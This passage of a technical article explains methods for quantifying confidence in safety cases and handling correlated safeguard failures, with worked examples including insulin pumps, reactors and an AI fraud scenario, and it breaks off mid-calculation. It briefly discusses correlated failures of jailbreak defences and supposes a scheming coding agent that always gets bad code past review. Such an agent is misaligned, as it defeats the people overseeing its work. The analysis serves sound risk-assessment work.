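Low confidence can also be a sign of thoroughness. Under both methods, adding an uncertain claim lowers the result, so an author who writes down 50 assumptions will score worse than one who makes the same assumptions without stating them. This makes the results a poor way to compare two developers' safety cases.

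### Matching the arithmetic to the argument

Sub-claims can support a parent claim in several ways, and Bloomfield and Rushby now use a different formula for each. The table shows the results of their formulas for the values 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8.

| How the three sub-claims support the parent | Formula | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | 1 − sum of doubts | At least 0.3 |
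| All are needed, and they are independent or each value is conditional on the earlier claims | Product | 0.432 |
| Each covers a separate third of the cases | Average | 0.767 |
| Each supports the whole parent claim, and their dependence is unknown | Largest value | At least 0.9 |
| Each supports the whole parent claim, and their doubts are independent | 1 − product of doubts | 0.992 |

Only the first two rows suit the seven-day claim. The results range from 0.3 to 0.992, so an assessor who chooses the formula without reading the argument can get a badly wrong result.

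The last row covers cases where different kinds of evidence support the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing supports it with 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, supports it with 90%. Multiplying the doubts gives 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. They then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are different enough, and get 89.5%.

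That final step seems too harsh, because 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone. If the two methods had the same blind spots, the assessor would still have the test results. Using 95% confidence for that case instead of zero gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply the averaging formula to hazards, weighting each by its share of the concern. For three hazards with weights of 60%, 30% and 10% and confidence of 90%, 95% and 80%, the result is 90.5%. This is a reasonable measure of how much of the concern the argument has dealt with. But if the risk model needs the probability that every hazard is under control, the assessor should multiply the confidences, which gives 68.4% if the three are independent.

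### Bayesian networks

None of these formulas represents a specific reason why two claims might be true or false together. A Bayesian network can, if the assessor supplies a probability for each variable under every combination of values of the variables that point to it. To find the probability of a claim, the assessor multiplies the probabilities within each case and adds the products for the cases in which the claim is true.

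Suppose there is an 80% chance that the developer's safety team has enough staff, and that staffing affects all three deadlines. The table uses invented values that keep the overall confidence in the three sub-claims at 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8.

| Sub-claim | Enough staff (80%) | Too few staff (20%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection on time | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Update on time | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
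| Shutdown on time | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| All three on time | 0.599 | 0.056 | 0.49 |

The last figure, 0.49, is 0.8 × 0.599 + 0.2 × 0.056. It is higher than the product, 0.432, because a shared cause makes the claims tend to be true together. For backup safeguards, where only one has to work, a shared cause instead lowers the chance that at least one works. The network is also easy to update with new information. If the assessor learns that the team has too few staff, confidence that all three claims are true falls from 0.49 to 0.056.

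The disadvantage of Bayesian networks is that they can need many inputs. A claim with seven true-or-false variables pointing to it needs 128 probabilities, unless the assessor assumes a simpler pattern. Software also can't work out the shared causes from a safety case diagram, because the diagram doesn't show them. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest using networks only for the parts of an argument where the dependencies are complicated.

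### Dempster-Shafer theory

A confidence of 0.5 might mean that the assessor has plenty of evidence on both sides or none at all. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, distinguishes these two cases. For a true-or-false claim, the assessor divides a total of 1 among belief that the claim is true, belief that it is false, and an uncommitted remainder.

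Dempster's rule combines two independent sources of evidence by multiplying each value from one source by each value from the other, discarding the products where the sources contradict each other, and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. In one published example, a fault tree analysis and test results both support the claim that a hazard's probability is below one in a million. The values for true, false and uncommitted are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 for the fault tree, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for the tests.

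- The contradictory pairs are 0.7 × 0.2 and 0.1 × 0.5, which add up to 0.19. Discarding them leaves 0.81.
- The pairs that support the claim are 0.7 × 0.5, 0.7 × 0.3 and 0.2 × 0.5, which add up to 0.66. Belief that it is true is 0.66 / 0.81, or 0.815.
- The same steps give 0.111 for belief that it is false and 0.074 for the uncommitted remainder.

Discarding the contradictions is questionable in safety work. When a test suggests a system is dangerous and an analysis suggests it is safe, engineers normally want to find out why the two disagree before calculating confidence.

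Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, avoid contradictions by setting belief that a claim is false to zero throughout. They reason that a finished safety case shouldn't contain claims its authors think are false. Each claim then has a single confidence value, and they use a network to calculate the values for higher-level claims. Two separate supports with confidence of 0.5 and 0.75 give 0.875 if the reasoning from each is certain, the same answer as multiplying the doubts (0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125) and subtracting the result from 1. Setting disbelief to zero simplifies the arithmetic, but the assessor can no longer record evidence against a claim.

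### Subjective logic

Subjective logic uses the same three quantities and calls them belief, disbelief and uncertainty. It adds a base rate, the probability the assessor would give the claim without any evidence. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, show how to get these values from a record of r successes and s failures:

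belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Suppose a developer has taken its system offline within a day in 16 of 18 emergency drills. Belief is 16/20, or 0.8, while disbelief and uncertainty are each 0.1.

The next step goes from a claim about drills to a claim about real emergencies. The assessor gives one opinion of the conclusion for the case where the premise is true and another for the case where it is false. In a worked example by Herd and colleagues, the first opinion has belief of 0.95 and uncertainty of 0.05, and the second is complete disbelief. Belief in the premise is 0.8, so belief in the conclusion is 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. Disbelief stays at 0.1, and uncertainty grows to 0.14 because the step itself is uncertain.

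A risk model usually needs a single number, which is belief plus the base rate times uncertainty. For the 18 drills and a base rate of 0.5, this is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.85. The base rate has little effect here, but with no drills the result would equal the base rate. An assessor who left it at the customary 0.5 would then be entering a 50% chance of success for an untried shutdown procedure.

### Do these methods work?

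In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related method, and one used a weighted average. The researchers reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed them to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine proposals. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for modification.

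One counterexample extends the Dempster-Shafer case above. A system has 21 hazards. Formal verification shows that its designers have eliminated the first 20, and each of these results gets 0.8 for true, 0.1 for false and 0.1 uncommitted. The fault tree and tests deal with the last hazard, for which belief is 0.815. The proposal averages belief across the hazards with equal weights, so belief that all 21 are under control is (20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21, or 0.801.

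Somebody then discovers that engineers entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof doesn't show what it should. Belief for that hazard drops to 0.05, and belief that it is not under control rises to 0.9. The new average is:

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

Overall belief has fallen by less than 0.04. The uncommitted remainder is still only 0.096, so the argument passes the proposal's test, which an argument fails if that remainder is very high compared with belief. An assessor who looked only at the final figure might approve a system with an uncontrolled hazard.

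With the product method, the failed proof would sharply reduce the calculated confidence, but the method is too pessimistic to begin with. Multiplying the original 21 belief values gives less than 1%, so anyone using it would have rejected the system even before the proof failed.

A second counterexample concerns a Bayesian network for the claim that a system is safe because its makers have eliminated hazards A and B. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

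Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the methods are accurate and found little. In the only experiment, 31 master's students rated arguments on a five-point scale. The tested method's ratings differed from the students' ratings by about as much as the students' own ratings differed when they repeated the task. This is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same students to set the method's parameters, and nobody knew whether the students were right. Graydon and Holloway concluded that there was no plausible justification for relying on these methods to decide whether a critical system should operate.

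Ten years later, this conclusion still seems right. A counterexample shows only that a method sometimes fails, but its inventors have to show that it usually works. Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests: whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

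### Replies to the review

Some researchers responded by designing methods to avoid the implausible results. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, blame several causes, including vague definitions of what it means for a claim to be true. They also explain why a Bayesian network can report high confidence when an important premise is false. The network adds up every way in which the conclusion could be true, including those in which a premise is false, and someone has to invent probabilities for these cases. Their method leaves those cases out and calculates only a lower limit:

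belief in the conclusion ≥ P(conclusion | all premises true) × P(all premises true)

Nešić and colleagues' method gave the results they expected on the cases that had caused trouble. They had built it with those cases in mind, so the results show that it avoids some known faults but don't establish that its figures are accurate.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples can't arise in their approach, because they calculate confidence only after reviewers have accepted every claim and every argument step. Reviewers would reject the claim about hazard 20 as soon as they learned about the faulty proof, so it doesn't matter that the calculation would be bad at detecting the problem. For the incomplete hazard list, they multiply the 90% by their confidence in the side-claim, which gives 0.09% if that confidence is 0.1%. The result falls, as it should, but it is again only the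 confidence that the argument supports, and a system can be safe even if its hazard list is very incomplete.

Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing on another objection, that an average depends on how finely the author divides the claims. Two sub-claims with confidence of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author splits the first into ten smaller claims, each at 95%, the average becomes 90.9%. They call this contrived and argue that confidence in the smaller claims would change. A simpler answer is that the smaller claims' weights should add up to the original claim's weight. The ten claims would then share half the total weight, and the average would remain 72.5%.

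Recent work has focused on consistency. Herd and colleagues use subjective logic to assign an opinion to every element of an argument and a fixed operation to every link. The operation depends on whether the sub-claims are all needed, are alternatives, or provide repeated support for one claim. They also require an explicit opinion about the reasoning in each step. In their example, even perfect evidence gives the top-level claim a belief of only 0.86, because each step adds some uncertainty.

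Fixed operations should help two assessors get the same answer from the same inputs, but they don't determine what the inputs should be. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the operations for combining claims and evidence assume independent evidence, and that this assumption is often false in practice, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model. The opinions in their example are illustrative, so the example can't show whether 0.86 corresponds to anything real.

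### What practitioners do

People who build and review safety cases mostly use other methods to assess confidence. In interviews with 19 practitioners, the most common were peer review, looking for defeaters, and comparing the argument with a checklist. The interviewees preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. They also described barriers to using confidence methods in general, including extra work, poor guidance, subjective judgements, and doubts about whether the methods were trustworthy. Herd and colleagues also describe the adoption of quantitative methods as weak.

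Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common each method is across whole industries, but the preference makes sense. A reviewer who finds the faulty proof for hazard 20 knows what to fix, which they couldn't learn from seeing a confidence of 0.765 instead of 0.801.

Expressing confidence in words can also mislead, though. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which contributed to a major strategic failure. They also cite the opposite mistake, from the Challenger space shuttle disaster of 1986, when managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were too low even though engineers had serious worries about the seals.

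### Putting the probability inside the argument

For a risk model, it is often better to argue for a probability directly than to calculate confidence in a true-or-false claim. In *Assessing confidence*, Bloomfield and Rushby advise authors who need a probability to make it part of the argument and justify it there. Some nuclear safety cases already do this, with top-level claims that state the probability of failure on demand.

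The developer in the cyber example could replace "monitoring detects all novel attacks within one day" with a claim about the share of attacks detected in that time. Suppose that records and realistic exercises support three such claims:

- Monitoring detects at least 90% of novel attacks within one day.
- The developer finishes at least 95% of updates within five days.
- The developer completes at least 98% of shutdowns within one day.

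At most 10% of cases miss the first deadline, 5% the second and 2% the third. Adding these shows that at most 17% miss at least one, whether or not the failures are related. If there are no delays in between and each update reaches the right conclusion, the developer takes the system offline within seven days for at least 83% of attacks. The arithmetic is the same as for adding doubts, but the 17% is a failure rate rather than a degree of doubt.

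The developer could still be wrong about the three rates. If the assessor is 99% confident in each claim, the doubts add up to at most 3%. The conservative formula for combining a claimed limit with the doubt about it then gives 0.17 + 0.03 − 0.17 × 0.03, or about 19.5%. An assessor who accepts these inputs can enter 19.5% for the chance that the system stays online for more than seven days after a novel attack. More than half of this chance comes from slow detection, so faster monitoring would probably reduce it most.

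## Handling steps that fail together

Adding the developer's three failure rates gave an upper bound of 17%, which holds whether or not the failures are related. Addition works because a single missed deadline can break the seven-day limit. When harm requires several safeguards to fail at once, the assessor multiplies their failure rates instead, and the result can be far too low if the safeguards tend to fail together.

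### How much dependence can matter

Suppose the makers of the insulin pump add an automatic cut-off to back up the alarm. Each safeguard fails in 5% of overdoses, and the patient comes to harm only if both fail. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of overdoses. But the cut-off might fail only when the alarm works, so that they never fail together, or it might fail exactly when the alarm does, so that they fail together 5% of the time. Without any assumption about dependence, the limits are:

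max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

With 40 overdoses a year, this means between 0 and 2 harmful ones, compared with 0.1 if the failures were independent. If either failure alone were enough to cause harm, the probability of harm would be between 5% and 10%, and 9.75% if the failures were independent. Wrongly assuming independence is therefore much more dangerous for backup safeguards than for steps that must all go right.

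The possible error from assuming independence grows with the number of safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers AI safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If ten of them failed independently, they would all fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they all had the same weakness, they could all fail together in 10% of cases, which is a billion times as often.

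An assessor can calculate the upper limit from the separate failure rates alone, so it is a good place to start. If the risk would be acceptable even at 5%, the assessor can stop there. Wisakanto and colleagues cite probability bounds analysis, an established method that uses ranges instead of single values, as a precedent for their broad likelihood bands.

### Why separate safeguards fail on the same cases

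Safeguards can fail together without sharing any parts, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose two companies build filters for the coding assistant, and each filter misses 1% of ordinary dangerous requests and 41% of cleverly disguised ones. If one dangerous request in ten is disguised, each filter misses 5% overall. Even if the filters fail independently within each group, the share that both miss is:

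0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 1.7%

This is nearly seven times the 0.25% that comes from multiplying the overall rates. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use the same idea to explain why programs that separate teams wrote for the same task didn't fail independently in experiments. They add that two different programs can still help a lot on average, but the experiments can't show how much they help a particular system.

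This problem also affects AI. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated one of these experiments with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and again found substantial common failures. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes a test of seven defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Failures were correlated in all 15 measurable pairs, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75, mostly because some cases were harder. If two safeguards each fail 5% of the time, correlations in that range would make them fail together 1.7% to 3.8% of the time.

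The most direct solution is to test the second safeguard on the cases that got past the first. In the example with two filters, the second misses 5% of all dangerous requests but 34% of those the first missed, so the event tree should use 34%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) makes this kind of measurement by scoring each defence on prompts that an attacker had refined against the others.

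### When the estimates are wrong together

Estimates can be wrong together even if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the pump's alarm and cut-off have nothing in common, but the same laboratory tested both. The assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that the laboratory did its job well and each safeguard fails in 2% of overdoses. There is a 20% chance that it did badly and each fails in 17%. The average for each safeguard is still 5%, but the average chance that both fail is:

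0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.17² ≈ 0.61%

This is more than twice the 0.25% that multiplying the averages gives. With 40 overdoses a year, it comes to an average of about one harmful overdose every four years. The actual rate will be about one every 60 years if the laboratory did well, or slightly more than one a year if it did badly.

The assessor can reduce this uncertainty by having another laboratory repeat the tests. More testing would show how often two filters miss the same disguised requests, but it wouldn't prevent those misses.

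In each run of a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer should draw the quality of the laboratory once and use it for both failure rates. If it draws the two rates separately, it will often pair a bad value for one with a good value for the other, so the average risk estimate will be too low and the range too narrow.

### Finding what the branches share

A safety case diagram usually shows neither kind of dependence. The assessor has to list the evidence, assumptions, teams, tools and AI models behind each branch and look for anything that appears in more than one branch. This requires reading the cited documents, because "external evaluators" in one branch and a named company in another may be the same people.

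For each repeated item, the assessor can ask whether a problem with it would make several safeguards fail, and whether it would make several estimates wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* mentions that monitoring, revision and shutdown might share a budget, a team or research insights, and that the decision to shut down depends on what monitoring finds. The table applies both questions to these items and to two invented ones, the exercise and the language model.

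| Shared item | What could fail together | Which estimates could be wrong together |
|---|---|---|
| Budget and team | Too few staff could slow all three activities | Staff who assess their own work may overrate all three |
| Research insights | Monitoring could miss a new kind of attack, and the revision could underrate it | Confidence in both activities may be too high |
| Monitoring reports | Without a report, nobody starts the revision or the shutdown | None directly |
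| One emergency exercise | Nothing | An easy exercise would make both revision and shutdown look fast |
| One language model that estimated every probability | Nothing | A bias in the model could affect every estimate |

Shared assumptions are harder to spot than shared staff. *Assessing confidence* gives the example of a test cited as evidence that an AI system lacks some ability, when its designers had assumed that AI systems lack that ability. If the assumption were wrong, both the test and the claim would be wrong.

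### Adding the common cause as an event

Once the assessor has found a shared cause, the simplest approach is to give it its own event in the risk model. Suppose the pump's alarm and cut-off rely on the same dose sensor, and a sensor fault disables both in 2% of overdoses. Each safeguard's 5% failure rate already includes those cases. In the other 98% of overdoses, each fails with probability 0.03 / 0.98, or about 3.1%. If those remaining failures are independent, the chance that both safeguards fail is:

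0.02 + 0.98 × 0.031² ≈ 2.1%

That is about 0.8 harmful overdoses a year, instead of 0.1. Nearly all of them come from the sensor, so a third safeguard that used the same sensor would barely help.

If nobody has measured the shared cause, engineers often assume that it accounts for a fixed share of each safeguard's failures, called the beta factor. With a beta factor of 10%, both pump safeguards fail in 0.7% of overdoses (0.005 + 0.045²). With 40%, the result is again 2.1%. The estimate therefore depends largely on the beta factor, and a value from studies of valves or pumps is poor evidence about AI safeguards.

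### A network with three variables

A single common-cause event works well when the cause disables everything at once, but a staff shortage only makes failures more likely. The earlier Bayesian network for staffing allowed for this, but it assumed that, at a given staffing level, a delay in one step didn't make a delay in another more likely. In the network below, staffing affects both detection and shutdown, and late detection also makes late shutdown more likely, perhaps because the team is by then dealing with more victims.

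Suppose the team is short of staff during 20% of novel attacks. Detection is late in 30% of those attacks and in 5% of the others. The fourth column of the table lists a probability for shutdown under each of the four combinations of staffing and detection. Together, these four probabilities are called shutdown's conditional probability table.

| Staffing | Detection | Chance of this combination | Chance of late shutdown, given the combination | Chance of the combination and a late shutdown |
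|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough | On time | 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Enough | Late | 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% | 2% | 0.08% |
| Too few | On time | 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% | 5% | 0.70% |
| Too few | Late | 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% | 14% | 0.84% |

Adding the last column shows that shutdown is late in 2% of attacks. Detection is late in 4% + 6%, or 10%. These overall rates match the developer's claims about the seven-day limit. In the network, both steps are late in 0.08% + 0.84%, or 0.92%, of attacks, which is more than four times the 0.2% that multiplying the two overall rates would give.

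The assessor can also use the network to update an estimate during an attack. If detection was late, the chance of a late shutdown rises from 2% to 0.92% / 10%, or 9.2%. If the developer always had enough staff, both would be late in only 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%, of attacks, assuming that staffing causes the delays and isn't just associated with them.

The network requires seven probabilities instead of two: one for staffing, two for detection and four for shutdown. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated values for them. But drawing the network is useful even before anyone has the numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest doing this to find out whether the dependencies are complicated enough to need a network.

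### Linking quantities with a copula

Many inputs to a risk model are quantities, such as the number of attacks or the loss from each one, and these can also be high together. Suppose criminals are equally likely to make 100 or 500 extortion attempts next year, and the average loss per attempt is equally likely to be $10,000 or $50,000. If the two are independent, the expected annual loss is $9 million. If they are always high or low together, perhaps because a better AI model increases both, the expected loss is $13 million, and the chance of a $25 million loss rises from 25% to 50%.

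A copula is a function that links quantities while leaving each one's distribution unchanged. In a simulation, it makes a draw from the top of one range more likely to come with a draw from the top of the other. The assessor must choose the link's strength and form. The Gaussian copula is a common choice. With a correlation of 0.5, it gives a 1.2% chance that two events, each with a 5% probability, both happen. Some other copulas with the same correlation make extreme values more likely to occur together, and records rarely contain enough extreme cases to show which copula is right.

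Touzet and colleagues complain that published AI risk estimates tend to overlook dependencies, and they include copulas among the tools that could help. A copula describes how strongly two quantities move together but not why, so assessors can't use it to predict the effect of hiring more staff. It is most useful when they have evidence of a link but can't identify the cause.

### What a second argument adds

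Safety engineers sometimes give two separate arguments, called legs, for the same claim, hoping that one will hold if the other is flawed. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) used a Bayesian network to study a two-legged argument that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One leg was a long series of tests without a failure, and the other was a formal verification that the system met its specification.

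The legs shared a weakness. The testing leg depended on an oracle, which decides whether the system passed each test, and the verification leg depended on the specification. An error in the specification could easily lead to an error in the oracle. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assumed that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that any system passes verification against a wrong specification.

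In one example, each leg of the argument alone left a 12% doubt about the claim, and both together left 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%, about a third of the correct figure. In another example, adding verification to testing reduced the doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%.

The benefit of using both legs depends heavily on whether the specification and the oracle are wrong together. In a simpler version of the model, the specification had a 20% chance of being wrong. With both legs, the doubt was 0.02% if the oracle was always right when the specification was wrong, and 9.8% if the oracle was always wrong too.

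More surprisingly, a second leg can reduce confidence. Littlewood and Wright found inputs that gave these results:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification only | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

On these inputs, the system had only about a 1% chance of passing verification against a correct specification, but it was certain to pass against a wrong one. Passing therefore raised the probability that the specification was wrong from 0.04% after the tests to 3.7% after the verification. A wrong specification almost always came with a wrong oracle, so the clean test record became less convincing too.

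Good test results alone can also lower confidence, for a similar reason. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because a broken oracle would also explain the lack of failures. Littlewood and Wright admit that some of their inputs look unrealistic, such as near certainty that the specification is correct, and they don't know whether real experts' beliefs would produce these effects. But the basic worry is reasonable. For example, if an automatic scorer reports that a chatbot refused all of 18,000 dangerous requests, someone should check that the scorer works correctly.

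These results also limit Bloomfield and Rushby's rule that two supporting arguments justify at least as much confidence as the stronger one. The rule treats confidence in each argument as fixed, but here the second argument lowered confidence in the first.

Before giving credit for a second leg, the assessor should therefore look for assumptions that both legs depend on. If a developer has shown that a model fails a set of hacking exercises, a second set graded by the same scorer adds little evidence. A trial in which novices attempt a realistic attack with and without the model's help would probably add more, because its result could be right even if the exercises were badly designed.

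### A backup that may be perfect

Some safeguards are so simple that they may have no design faults, which makes dependence easier to handle. Littlewood and Rushby's example is the Sizewell B reactor, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. One uses about 100,000 lines of software, and the other is hard-wired and much simpler.

Call the complex system A and the simple one B. B is "perfect" if it will never fail in a way that matters, however long it runs. If pA is the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand and pB is the probability that B is not perfect, Littlewood and Rushby show that:

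P(both fail on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

To prove this, Littlewood and Rushby start from the fact that both systems can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. They assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so they need the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect doesn't change from one demand to the next. Once pA and pB are known, learning that B is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on a particular demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied. The chance that B fails on a demand can't be multiplied by pA in the same way, because a difficult demand could make both systems fail.

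If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the chance that both fail on the same demand is at most 1 in 100,000. This bound holds only if either system can prevent the harm by itself, the two share almost no equipment, and A's failure rate reflects the demands that occur in real use. The calculation leaves out hardware breakdowns, which need separate treatment.

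In practice, the assessor has only estimates of pA and pB, and these could be wrong together. For instance, a failure of A during testing might reveal that the engineers had misunderstood what the reactor needed, which would cast doubt on B as well. Littlewood and Rushby cover such cases with a common-cause probability, C, and assume that both systems certainly fail if the common cause is present:

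P(both fail on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

Here PA and PB are the assessor's estimates assuming there is no common cause. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, in line with a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults. With the figures above, the bound becomes 2 in 100,000, and further work on B could at most halve it.

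It is also hard to show that B is perfect, because a perfect system and one that fails once in a billion demands would both pass any realistic number of tests. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the Probability of Failure on Demand*, therefore ask only that B be "quasi-perfect", meaning that its failure probability is below some tiny limit, ε. If pB is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound is:

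ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

If ε is 1 in 1,000,000, the example's bound rises only from 1 in 100,000 to 1.1 in 100,000. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the bound rises to about 11 in 100,000, so ε has to be very small for the method to be worthwhile.

A filter that runs on a large language model is too complicated for anyone to claim that it is perfect or quasi-perfect. A mechanical limit on the speed of RobotCorp's robots might qualify, with code review as the complex system that sometimes fails. If a scheming coding agent had learned to get bad code past review every time, pA would be 1, and the bound would weaken to the chance that the speed limit has a flaw.

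## A worked transfer from safety claims to annual risk

This fraud example combines the steps so far, and all its numbers are invented. A company runs an AI service that writes messages and prepares documents. Each year, criminals ask it for help with 40 serious attempts to trick firms into paying false invoices. An attempt succeeds 10% of the time without the service's help and 30% of the time with it.

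The company's safety case includes two claims about safeguards:

- Filters stop 95% of requests for help with fraud.
- Monitoring stops 80% of the rest in time, before the help makes any difference.

Both safeguards rely on the same classifier, a model that scores how suspicious a request looks. The filters block any request with a high score. Monitoring suspends a customer's account if lower scores form a pattern across their conversations. An assessor wants to know how many extra frauds succeed each year because of the service.

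### From the claims to a pathway

The pathway has four events: a criminal asks for help, the filters miss the request, monitoring doesn't stop it in time, and the fraud succeeds because of the help. The first has a rate of 40 a year. The next two have probabilities of 5% and 20%, the shares of requests that each safeguard fails to stop. These probabilities can be multiplied because the company measured monitoring only on requests that had got past the filters.

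The last event has a probability of 20%, the difference between 30% and 10%. Of every 100 attempts with help, 30 succeed, but 10 of those would have succeeded anyway. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do the same for cyberattacks, subtracting the harm without AI from the harm with it for each pathway, then adding up the results. The 10% has to be the success rate of criminals using their usual tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, so a comparison with people who had no search engine would make the 20% too high.

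The example also assumes that each criminal makes one request and, if blocked, carries on alone. If each made three requests, and each request had a separate 5% chance of getting through, about 14% of criminals would get past the filters instead of 5%.

The assessor should check that the company ran enough tests to support its two claims. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends calculating the number needed before the tests begin. If the filters block 59 test requests in a row, the company can be 95% confident that they block at least 95% of such requests. For monitoring, 14 detections in a row support a claim of at least 80% with the same confidence. But monitoring only receives the requests that the filters miss, so if they miss 1 in 20, the red team needs to send about 280 requests for 14 to reach monitoring.

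### The claims as stated

If both claims are true, the expected number of extra frauds a year is:

40 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.08

Four attempts a year would succeed without the service, and 12 would if it helped everyone who asked. On these figures, the safeguards prevent 99% of the 8 extra frauds a year, which leaves one extra fraud every 12 or 13 years.

The calculation keeps the number of attempts at 40, but a helpful AI service might lead more people to try. Murray and colleagues expect more attempts when success is more likely, though they leave this link out of their model. Suppose the service attracts 10 more attempts a year. If the criminals behind these attempts give up when the filters block them, the total rises only to 0.11. If they go ahead without help, about one of them succeeds each year, and the total is 1.1. Neither claim in the safety case covers this, because the filters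 can work as described and still not discourage anyone.

### When the classifier assumption is false

Both claims assume that the classifier recognises real fraud requests as well as it recognised the test requests. The assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that this is false, perhaps because the testers wrote requests unlike those of real criminals. In that case, the filters would stop only 50% of requests, and monitoring would stop only 40% of the rest.

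As with any argument that might be flawed, the assessor calculates the risk in both cases and weights each by its probability.

| | Assumption true (90%) | Assumption false (10%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the filters miss | 5% | 50% | 9.5% |
| Share of those that monitoring misses | 20% | 60% | 24% |
| Requests both miss | 1% | 30% | 3.9% |
| Extra frauds a year | 0.08 | 2.4 | 0.312 |

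It would be easy to average each safeguard separately and multiply the results:

40 × 0.095 × 0.24 × 0.20 ≈ 0.18

This is too low because both safeguards work worse if the assumption is false. The filters then miss ten times as many requests, so more than half of the requests that reach monitoring come from that case. On average, monitoring therefore misses 41% of the requests it gets, not 24%, and 40 × 0.095 × 0.41 × 0.20 gives 0.312 again.

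Nuclear engineers call this kind of link a state-of-knowledge correlation. Deng (2018) observes that entering the average of every input gives roughly the right mean only when the assessor ignores the correlation. Ignoring correlation is an easy mistake to make in AI risk models too. Anterola and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that their model omits correlation between the stages of an attack.

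The case with only a 10% chance of being true contributes 0.24 of the 0.312, about three-quarters. The common-cause formula in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* assumes that the cause defeats both barriers completely. If a bad classifier did that here, the expected number of extra frauds would be 0.87 a year.

### A pathway outside the safety case

The safety case covers only customers whose requests go through the filters. The company also sells an unfiltered version to a few approved businesses, and the assessor expects somebody at one of them to attempt a serious fraud with it once every four years. With the same 20-point increase in the chance of success, this adds 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 successful frauds a year.

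The total is therefore 0.312 + 0.05 = 0.362 expected extra frauds per year, or about one every three years. We can add the expected numbers even if the pathways are related, as long as no attempt is counted in both.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, distinguishes uncertainty about a model's parameters, about the model itself, and about its completeness. The 0.05 makes the fraud estimate more complete, but it accounts only for an omission that the assessor noticed. Murray and colleagues mention a "leak" term for causes missing from the model. They set theirs to zero for simplicity, but admit they may have missed some paths. The fraud estimate has no leak term either, so 0.362 covers only the two pathways described.

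### The chance of at least one extra fraud

To check a limit on the chance of any extra fraud in a year, the assessor needs a probability instead of an expected number. If frauds happen independently at a steady average rate, the Poisson formula gives the chance of at least one in a year:

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−rate)

The rate is 0.08 + 0.05, or 0.13, if the classifier assumption is true, and 2.4 + 0.05, or 2.45, if it is false. The assessor applies the formula to each case before averaging:

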